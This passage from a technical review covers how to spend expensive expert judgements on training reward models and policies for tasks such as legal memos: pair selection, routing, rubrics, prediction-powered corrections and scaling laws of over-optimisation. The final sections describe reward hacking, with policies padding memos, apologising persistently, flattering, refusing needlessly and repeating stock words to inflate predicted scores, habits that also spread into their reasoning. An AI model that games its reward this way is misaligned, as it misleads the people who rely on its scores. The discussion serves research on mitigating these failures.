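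The two methods also predict gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues began with a strong reward model that could already tell good answers from bad ones before the judge had labelled anything. The implicit reward used by Oh and colleagues is zero for every answer at the start of training, because π and π₀ are then the same model. The earliest gaps therefore contain no information about what the judge prefers, and later ones mostly reflect what the policy has already learned. The variety of a model's answers also doesn't measure uncertainty about the judge's preferences, because a model may phrase a refusal in many ways that the judge would rate the same.

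Choosing prompts could also hurt results. DRTS takes one pair from every prompt, so it covers the same range of subjects as random selection. A method that concentrates on the least predictable prompts may include too few ordinary ones, which could explain why its win rates were sometimes much lower.

Random selection was also a weaker baseline in Melikidze and colleagues' study than in Oh and colleagues'. Melikidze and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of answer pairs from 30 models, where a random pair often contains two answers unlike anything the trained model would write. Oh and colleagues updated their random pairs as the model changed during training.

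Neither study used human judges. An AI judge that scores each answer separately gives the same verdict every time, even if two answers are nearly equal. People often disagree about such pairs with one another, or with themselves a week later. Rules that favour pairs with even odds would then use most of the budget on the least reliable verdicts, which is an argument for choosing pairs with larger gaps. But reward models handle general chat well and are likely to predict less accurately for legal memos, so a rule that depends on predicted gaps would lose some of its advantage there. Melikidze and colleagues' AI judge agreed with people on only 63% of the comparisons in one test, so their results may not carry over to human judges even for general chat.

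### How many judgements it takes to rank answers correctly

Asking about close pairs is easier to justify when the aim is to predict which answer the expert would prefer in every pair. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) represents the difference between two answers as a list of numbers, z, and assumes that the true gap is a weighted sum of those numbers, zᵀθ*. The learner has to estimate the weights θ* well enough to get the sign of every gap right.

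A wide margin of error does no harm if the whole range lies above zero, because the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule therefore picks the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty,

margin of error − |estimated gap|.

In the example with three answers, adding the two uncertainties as a rough margin of error gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for A and B, 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6 for A and C, and 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 for B and C. The rule picks A and B, the only pair whose order is still in doubt.

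The number of judgements that a problem requires depends on its gaps. Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty by

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of [ zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (zᵀθ*)² ], where H(λ) = Σ λ_z p_z(1 − p_z) z zᵀ.

λ_z is the share of judgements that goes to pair z. The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap and the denominator is the square of the true gap, so difficulty rises quickly as gaps shrink. If the pairs have nothing in common, ρ* is the sum of 1/(p(1 − p) × gap²) over all pairs. A pair with a gap of 2 contributes 2.4 and a pair with a gap of 0.5 contributes 17.0. If these are the only two pairs, the closer one should get 88% of the judgements. Splitting them equally would raise the total number of judgements needed by about 75%.

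The saving can be much larger with many pairs. Zhao and Jun consider d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε. A common method, designed to make every estimate equally precise, needs on the order of d/ε² judgements, while their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 judgements compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

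The paper also presents a more elaborate algorithm, with a proof that the number of judgements it needs grows mainly with ρ*. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, even when the actual problem was easy. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this main term by more than a constant factor, as long as the gaps are not too large. But the proof requires the algorithm to collect the comparisons from its main rounds a second time at the end, because the final estimate must rest on pairs chosen without regard to the answers. The proof also assumes that the weighted sum is exactly right and that repeated judgements of the same pair are independent, which they are not if the expert remembers her last answer.

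Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only the weights that turned its features into scores, requesting labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons the rule chose predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. Their picks for the best of eight new answers also got higher average ratings from two larger reward models, although some of the differences were too small to be conclusive.

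Always picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap can work badly. Zhao and Jun tried this rule in the simulation they used to test the elaborate algorithm. Of the 100 pairs, 40 were close, and all 40 differed along the same direction. The rule used its labels on those pairs, which gave little information about anything else, and it did much worse than every other method. The simulation used 10,000 to 20,000 labels, many times the number available for legal memos.

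Judgements on very close pairs may also have little practical value. If the true gap is 0.1, the expert prefers the better memo only 52.5% of the time. It takes about 1,100 judgements, costing $55,000, for the majority to favour the better memo with 95% probability. Yet a client would hardly notice if the developer got the order wrong. This may partly explain why rules that suit ranking do poorly at training a policy.

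Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapt the Swiss tournament used in chess, where players with similar scores meet in each round so that few games have predictable results. Their version pairs items at random in the first round, then chooses the pairs with the highest p(1 − p) until no informative pairs remain. They simulated 100 items with known values and a judge whose choices were partly random. The tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to estimate the values better than the tournament did.

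The sevenfold saving applies to ranking a small, fixed set. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears 50 times. A developer training a reward model on 1,000 comparisons would rather show the expert 2,000 different memos once each, because the model has to learn what good memos have in common. The tournament could still help rank 20 finalists, such as competing versions of a system. But it has to run in rounds, so ten rounds would take ten weeks if the experts need a week for each.

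A single reward model can be enough to estimate uncertainty. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train one network and then calculate how much its last layer could change without fitting the comparisons noticeably worse. The plausible weights approximately follow a normal distribution around the trained ones, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a language model, the last layer has only about 512 weights, so the calculation is manageable. To form each pair, the method draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and picks the answer they score highest. It picks the second answer using a mixture of two scores, one for the answer's strength and one for how uncertain the comparison's result would be.

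Cercola and colleagues tested their method on finding the lowest point of a mathematical function with a long, curved valley. They compared it with preferential Bayesian optimisation, an established method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. With two variables, their method's final error was 44% lower on average over five runs. With ten variables, the older method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while theirs used all 4,000. Much of this advantage comes from using a neural network that can handle more data. A separate test of 38 runs varied only the selection rule, and an equal mixture of strength and uncertainty found the lowest point with fewer comparisons than either alone. That test had only two variables, and a legal memo is far more complex.

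### When random choice is the sensible default

Random choice is the best starting point for a developer who plans to train a reward model on 1,000 comparisons of the current policy's memos. Melikidze and colleagues found little benefit from selection for reward models, and Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit for answers from the current policy. Selection rules also failed in Ye and Benton's experiments with written feedback. Zhao and Jun did find gains from selection on human judgements, but in a setting where only the last layer learns.

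The developer can improve on random choice without extra judgments by taking one random pair from each of the 1,000 questions. The same number of judgments would cover only about 36 questions if people judged all 28 pairs for each.

A small budget also makes it hard to tell whether a rule works. Suppose a rule would raise the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 73%, and that on 15% of test pairs, only one of the two models trained with and without the rule is right. Detecting the improvement reliably would take about 1,300 test comparisons, more than the entire budget. An expected gain that small does not justify using a rule that could also make the results worse.

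Selection is more promising when the answers come from models of very different quality and the developer trains directly on the pairs with DPO. Choosing pairs with large gaps in predicted reward is then reasonable, provided a good reward model for the subject already exists. Without one, the first few hundred pairs have to be random because there are no useful predictions to guide the selection.

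The comparisons used to test a reward model should be chosen at random, however the training pairs were chosen. A model that is right on 75% of random pairs might be right on 55% of close pairs and 95% of pairs with a large gap, and the developer could not judge from either of the last two figures how far to trust its scores.

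## Combining cheap judges with expensive ones

An AI judge can compare all 28,000 pairs of memos for far less than an expert charges to compare 1,000, but some of its verdicts will be wrong. A developer with both can use the expert's time to train a small evaluator, decide cases that are hard for the AI judge, write the criteria the AI judge applies, or measure its errors and correct for them.

### Training a small evaluator

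*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how useful 1,700 expert scores could be. The "expert" was a GPT model, which scored answers from 0 to 5 and gave its reasons. The policy was Llama-2 7B, an open model that is now old and weak. It was first trained on about 3,000 example answers, then wrote four answers to each of 16,800 prompts.

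They trained another copy of Llama-2 on 1,500 of the expert's scores and used the remaining 200 to pick the best version. This evaluator then scored the answers the expert had not seen. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a pair for DPO. That produced about 15,000 pairs, roughly nine times the number of expert queries.

The table shows how much the policy improved, in percentage points, when the expert scored randomly chosen answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, taken with or without five worked examples. The policy started at 3.2% on AlpacaEval 2, 43.1% on MMLU with the examples and 42.5% without them.

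| Expert scores | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | −0.83 | +0.19 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.62 | +0.35 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +1.20 | −0.23 |

When Chen and colleagues used the 1,700 scores directly, without training an evaluator, the improvement was less than 0.1 points. Choosing a varied set of answers for the expert to score usually worked a little better than choosing at random, with gains of up to 1.33, 1.38 and 0.54 points for 1,700 scores.

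Adding expert scores made the evaluator more accurate but did not always improve the policy. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weak evaluator's errors may protect the policy from over-optimisation. Chance is another possible explanation, because repeated runs often differed from each other by as much as the results in the table did.

The results also depended on whose answers the expert scored. In one version, the expert scored the 3,000 human-written example answers. Most were good, so only 200 remained after the team balanced high and low scores, and the final policy gained just 0.02 points on MMLU with examples. An evaluator must be trained on the policy's own bad answers to learn to recognize them.

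### Sending the hard cases to the expert

Routing means letting the AI judge decide most cases and sending the rest to a person. Suppose an AI judge compares 5,000 pairs of memos and agrees with the expert on 75% of them, which leaves 1,250 errors. Its confidence is high on 3,000 pairs, where it agrees with her 85% of the time, and low on the other 2,000, where it agrees 60% of the time. If the expert judges 1,000 of the low-confidence pairs, she corrects about 400 errors, compared with about 250 if she judges 1,000 pairs chosen at random from all 5,000.

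The saving depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts its accuracy. Even here, the judge mislabels 450 of the confident pairs, and the expert never sees them. If the judge is confident because a memo is fluent, these errors will include fluent memos that get the law wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' robotics method, ROVED, has the same weakness, since it never sends the oracle a pair on which its two cheap sources of labels agree.

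Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied a similar choice for mathematics problems whose correct answers are expensive to obtain. Without them, a developer can have the policy attempt each problem eight times and treat the most common answer as correct. Training on these majority answers worked at first, but performance then collapsed. Where the majority was wrong, training made the wrong answer more common, so later majorities were wrong more often. When the team removed every problem with a wrong majority answer, training stayed stable.

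Some wrong labels do more damage than others. The algorithm turns the eight rewards for a problem into advantages, which determine how strongly it encourages or discourages each attempt:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Wang and colleagues measure the value of a correct label by the distance between the advantages it would give and those the majority answer gives:

gap = √( Σ (A_i − Ã_i)² ),

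where Ã_i is the advantage based on the majority answer. Suppose four attempts end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9. The majority answer is 12, so training rewards those four attempts.

| Correct answer | Attempts that reached it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Something else | 0 | 2.8 |

A label is most valuable here if the correct answer is 15, because training would otherwise discourage three correct attempts and encourage four wrong ones. If no attempt was correct, the label only keeps the policy from learning a wrong answer.

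The developer can't calculate the gap before buying the label, so the team's method, CARE, predicts it with two small networks. Their inputs include the policy's internal activations, the lengths of the attempts and how the final answers are distributed. The first network estimates the chance that the majority answer is correct. The second estimates how many of the other attempts are correct, which is all the formula needs when the majority is wrong. CARE then sorts the problems into three groups:

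- It keeps the majority answer where that answer looks most reliable, and gives it less weight the less certain it is.
- It buys the correct answer where the predicted gap is largest.
- It drops the remaining problems from that round of training.

With models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, CARE kept 25% of the problems, obtained labels for 20% and dropped 55%. The training set had 17,398 problems, so CARE obtained about 3,500 labels in each of two passes. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

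| Training labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct answers chosen at random, majority answers for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct answers with the largest true gaps, majority answers for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% correct answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
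| All correct answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Obtaining correct answers for a random 20% of problems barely changed the results, because the wrong majority answers remained in the rest. Random selection did better when the team trained only on the correct answers it had obtained. CARE even beat a method given the true gaps, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from dropping doubtful labels. With 40% of the labels, the smallest model did as well as it did when trained on all of them.

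However, CARE requests labels only for problems that the first network flags as unreliable, and both networks learn from those labels. If all eight attempts at a problem contain the same mistake, CARE may keep the wrong answer without checking it. Requesting labels for a few randomly chosen problems that were not flagged would reveal such errors.

The experiments covered only mathematics and logic puzzles, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. A program can count how many attempts end in 15, but legal memos have no single final answer to count. A developer could still divide memos into the same three groups by an AI judge's confidence. The results suggest dropping the doubtful ones if the expert has no time to review them.

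### Writing the criteria once

A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must contain. The expert writes it, a language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a memo gives 5 points for relying on the current statute, 3 for answering the strongest counter-argument and 2 for stating the filing deadline. A memo that has the right statute and deadline but ignores the counter-argument gets 7/10 = 0.7.

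A rubric makes sense when the policy will answer the same question many times. If an expert needs three hours to write one, at $100 an hour, it costs $300, as much as six direct judgements at $50 each. If the policy writes eight memos on that question in each of ten rounds of training, the rubric can be used to score all 80. But $50,000 buys only 166 such rubrics, so the policy would train on a narrow set of questions. One rubric for all memos on employment law would cover far more questions, but it couldn't include the statute or deadline that decides a particular case.

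A model that is a poor judge of a memo's overall quality may still apply a specific rubric well, because checking whether the memo cites a given statute is easier than judging its overall quality. General criteria help less. Melikidze and colleagues' AI judge scored four general qualities separately but agreed with people on only 63% of comparisons in one test.

The expert can test a rubric by scoring 50 memos directly and looking for those that meet every criterion but are still bad. Each one points to a missing criterion. The expert needs to repeat the test during training, because the policy can learn to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

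### Errors that cheap judges share

A developer might hope to replace the expert with several AI judges and average their scores. Suppose each judge's score differs from the expert's by a shared error b plus random noise with standard deviation σ, independent for each judge. The mean squared error of an average of k judges is

b² + σ²/k.

With b = 5 points and σ = 10, one judge has a mean squared error of 125. Averaging ten judges reduces it to 35, but averaging even a million would leave it at about 25, because the average would still be five points too high.

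AI judges share errors. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, the answer they read first and answers from models similar to themselves. A developer can deal with the order bias by showing each pair in both orders. Using judges from different companies may reduce the bias towards similar models, but the judges could all still favour long answers.

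A judge that scores every memo five points too high does no harm in training, because the algorithm compares each score with the average for the same question. But if the judge adds five points only to long memos, the policy can raise its score by writing more.

Collecting more scores from one judge doesn't remove its errors either. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) estimated differences in quality between machine-translation systems. With scores only from GEMBA, a language-model judge, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

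### Correcting a cheap score with a few expert ones

Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 memos an average score of 72. An expert scores a random 100 of them, and her scores average 5 points lower than the judge's. The corrected estimate of the average expert score is 72 − 5 = 67. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops this idea into a general statistical method.

Let g be the cheap score and y the expert score. There are N items with only a cheap score and n with both. The estimate is

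θ̂ = (1/N) Σ λ g(x_i) + (1/n) Σ [ y_j − λ g(x_j) ],

where the first sum covers the N items and the second the n items. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the cheap judge. With λ = 0, it is the average of the expert scores alone, and with λ = 1, it is the full correction in the example.

The cheap judge's bias cancels for any fixed λ. If the n items are a random sample from the same population as the N, the expected value of the estimate is

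λE[g] + E[y] − λE[g] = E[y].

The two sums use different items, so their variances add. If σ_g and σ_y are the standard deviations of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between them,

Var(θ̂) = λ²σ_g²/N + (σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_g + λ²σ_g²)/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

λ* = (ρσ_y/σ_g) × N/(N + n),

Var(θ̂) = (σ_y²/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(N + n)).

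An estimate from the expert scores alone would have a variance of σ_y²/n. When cheap scores are plentiful, N/(N + n) is close to 1, so the correction multiplies this variance by about 1 − ρ². The developer therefore needs only about 1 − ρ² times as many expert scores to reach the same precision.

The next table shows what 100 expert scores are worth. The second column applies to comparisons in which each answer wins half the time, so the correlation is twice the agreement rate, minus 1. The last column assumes that both scores have the same variance.

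| Correlation | Agreement on comparisons | Worth with the best λ | Worth with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 196 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 526 | 500 |

So a weak judge saves few expert scores. One that agrees with people on 63% of comparisons, as Melikidze and colleagues' did in that test, has a correlation of only 0.26 and saves about 7% of them. The expert's consistency also limits the correlation. If she gives her usual verdict 85% of the time, no judge can be expected to agree with her more often than that, so the correlation can't exceed 0.7.

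With the weight λ set to 1, a poor judge makes the estimate worse than it would be without the judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and adjusts λ to the quality of the predictions. If the correlation is negative, the best λ is also negative, so even a judge that tends to prefer worse answers can help.

Gao and colleagues tested the correction on six sets of translations. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 items with human scores and 800 without. With the correction, the GEMBA intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone. Having the two systems translate different sentences, rather than the same ones, raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

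The usual margin of error can be too small when there are few expert scores. The developer has to estimate λ and the variance from the same small sample, and a few unusual scores can distort both. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test produced false positives too often. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the observed differences to see how large a result chance can produce, was more reliable.

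The correction also works with routing if the developer selects cases at random with known probabilities. Let q_i be the probability that item i goes to the expert, and let S_i be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The estimate becomes

(1/N) Σ [ g_i + (S_i/q_i)(y_i − g_i) ],

where N now counts all the items. In the example with 5,000 pairs, the expert could judge 10% of the 3,000 confident pairs and 35% of the 2,000 unsure ones, which uses the same 1,000 judgements. She would find about 45 errors among the confident pairs, each of which counts ten times, and 280 among the unsure ones, each of which counts 1/0.35 times. The estimated total is 450 + 800 = 1,250, which is correct. If she sees no confident pairs at all, their q is zero and no calculation can recover the missing errors.

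### Training with the correction

Subtracting 5 points from every memo's score would correct the average but leave training unchanged. To affect the policy, the correction has to apply to the training loss. Xia and colleagues do this for DPO:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π; AI label) + (1/n) Σ [ ℓ(π; expert label) − ℓ(π; AI label) ],

where ℓ is the usual DPO loss for one pair. The second sum covers the pairs with both labels. If the AI judge prefers the longer answer too often, the expert's disagreements on those pairs push the policy back.

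To simulate AI labels, they reversed a random 40% of the labels in preference datasets. They then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In a fourth test, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a larger one supplied labels in place of human ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

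| Task | AI and true labels mixed | With the correction | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In these results, the correction works better than treating all labels as equally good. We can't tell whether the AI labels helped, because Xia and colleagues did not report a model trained only on the 20% of true labels. Labels with 40% random errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the true ones. With λ = 1, as in the loss above, the variance formula implies that 100 expert labels combined with these AI labels would be only about as informative as 63 expert labels alone, so leaving out the AI labels might have worked as well or better. Random errors are also easier to handle than a shared bias, because they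 don't favour any particular kind of answer.

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same correction to image-generating models and includes the missing comparison. It uses 1,250 pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by Qwen, a model that reads images and text and whose labels matched human labels on about 80% of pairs. An 80% agreement rate gives a correlation of 0.6, enough to reduce the number of human labels needed by 36% with the best λ.

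Their loss is equivalent to changing the label on each pair that a person has judged. If the person's label is z and the AI label is g, both 0 or 1, the new label is

g + (5,000/1,250) × (z − g) = g + 4(z − g).

If the AI's label and the person's agree, the label stays the same. If the AI's label is 0 and the person's is 1, the new label is 4. When the model is undecided about a pair, this new label pulls it towards the person's choice seven times as strongly as an ordinary label would.

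The table gives results for two image models, SD1.5 and SDXL, and two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. The measure is PickScore, an automatic prediction of how much people will like an image.

| Model and dataset | 1,250 human labels | With AI labels added, uncorrected | With AI labels added, corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
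| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On FiFA, the corrected mixture performed as well as 5,000 human labels. On HPDv2, even the extra human labels made almost no difference, so there was little room for improvement. In another test, Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the number of AI labels. Without the correction, PickScore peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed near 21.9.

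One result casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. The team also tried labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With the correction, SD1.5 still reached 21.90 on FiFA, compared with 21.76 for the human labels alone. Such labels can't have taught the model what people prefer, so some of the improvement may come from another effect of the altered loss, such as the heavier weight on some human labels, or from chance.

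The correction can fail if the developer trains the cheap judge on the same expert labels used to measure its errors. Pham and colleagues warn of this when the policy supplies its own labels. A model that has memorised the expert's 1,000 verdicts reproduces all of them, so its measured error is zero even though it still makes mistakes on new pairs. The developer could train the judge on 500 verdicts and measure its errors on the other 500, but then each task gets only half the data.

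*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a more efficient method when the judge has to be trained from scratch. The developer divides the 1,000 verdicts into, say, ten groups and trains ten judges, leaving out a different group each time. The developer then measures each judge's errors on the group it has not seen, and labels the pairs without verdicts using the ten judges' average prediction. Every verdict helps both to train judges and to measure their errors. In the paper's tests, this consistently gave more precise results than setting aside part of the data, and the results varied less.

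The correction also becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the expert's verdicts apply to older answers. Xia and colleagues tested a version that reweights the old verdicts as the policy writes new answers during training. On summaries, the correction raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, well below the 85.3% from training with all true labels. Reweighting can't correct for mistakes that the old policy never made, so the expert has to judge some of the new memos.

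## Training against predicted scores and refreshing them

A developer can keep training on a reward model's predictions for as long as it can pay for computing, and the predicted scores will almost always keep rising. But the expert's opinion of the memos usually improves for a while and then gets worse, because the policy learns to write memos that the reward model overrates. Training past that turning point is called over-optimisation.

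### How over-optimisation happens

Suppose the starting policy writes three kinds of memo. About half are sound, about half are ordinary, and one in a thousand is padded with irrelevant case law. The expert scores them 70, 60 and 30, respectively. The reward model matches the expert's scores for sound and ordinary memos but gives padded ones 80, because it learned from a few hundred comparisons that longer memos tend to be better.

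Training makes high-scoring memos more frequent. In the table, the first column is the factor by which ten extra points of predicted score multiply a memo's odds. The last column measures drift, the distance between the current policy π and the starting policy π₀, by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

This is the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made an answer, averaged over the answers the policy now writes and measured in nats.

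| Factor | Sound | Ordinary | Padded | Predicted score | Expert score | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 8.9% | 1.8% | 69.3 | 68.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 82.6% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 71.6 | 63.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 0.03% | 66.7% | 76.7 | 43.3 | 4.2 |

At first, the policy replaces ordinary memos with sound ones, and both scores rise. Once few ordinary memos remain, the predicted score can rise further only if the policy writes more padded memos. A developer who watches only the predicted score sees steady progress throughout.

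*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy apologised persistently until training collapsed. Lambert lists excessive apology, flattery and needless refusals among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

### The curves

Tracing the expert's curve takes a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy by two methods. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one with the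 highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy itself. With d = √KL, the gold scores followed

R_bon(d) = d (α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R_RL(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. The second formula has zero slope at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score peaks at βd. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 after a drift of 20 nats. Reducing β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to 106 nats, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more training before the score starts to fall.

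Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning caused far more drift than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a drift limit that is safe for one method can't be applied to the other.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β followed no simple formula as the data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. The 2,000 threshold comes from GPT-3 models and a very broad mix of instructions, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons may have enough in other settings, as Christiano and colleagues' robots needed only 700.

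Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. If the predicted score is the true score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, a rise in the predicted score brings a rise in the true score that is smaller by the factor

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the two variances are equal, the true score rises five points for every ten points of predicted improvement. For the true score to fall, the policy has to reach answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as the padded memos. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to this effect. Their experiments leave out the gold judge's own mistakes, but a human expert who misses fluently written errors would keep raising her scores while the memos got worse.

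### What later work confirmed and revised

Direct methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the RL formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 well, though a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same rise and fall in a wide range of simulated environments, which suggests that the problem is not specific to language models.

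The missing formula for data came from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that, if true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain from M comparisons and a drift of at most K nats cannot exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A drift of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, while M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the smaller number sets the limit. The drift allowance should therefore grow with log M. A larger allowance invites over-optimisation, and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

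Under this formula, the ceiling rises slowly with extra data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 5,000 raises it by 10% when p = 1 and by 23% when p = 0.01.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew in line with √(log M), which explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. But they always collected 300 comparisons per question, so 600 comparisons covered only two questions. Part of the measured growth must come from adding questions, and a developer who spreads 600 comparisons over 600 questions may do better than the curve implies. The tests also used best-of-n and reweighted existing answers, but did not train a policy or use human labels.

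Recent models still over-optimise predicted scores. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on counselling replies and on short stories. Predicted scores rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. Such habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the internet forum behind the story prompts grew from 1% to 59%.

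### Brakes on over-optimisation

The most common brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The policy then trains on

r̂(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where r̂ is the predicted score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller drift, which had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

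Early stopping needs no penalty, but the developer has to detect when the lawyer's scores peak. At $50 per memo, each check of 100 memos costs $5,000. Ye and Benton found that the peak's position can vary a great deal from run to run, so the developer can't time it once and skip the checks in later runs.

Another option is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues proposed this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). As with averaging AI judges, this cannot remove a bias that all the models share, such as overrating long memos.

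Baldo and colleagues penalise bad habits as they appear during training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their predicted scores and looks for an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model then checks every new answer for the patterns found and subtracts half a point for each one it contains. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and the writing score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The method used no new expert scores, but it can find only the faults that a language model recognises, so it would probably catch padded memos sooner than memos that misread a statute. The same model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which may have favoured the method.

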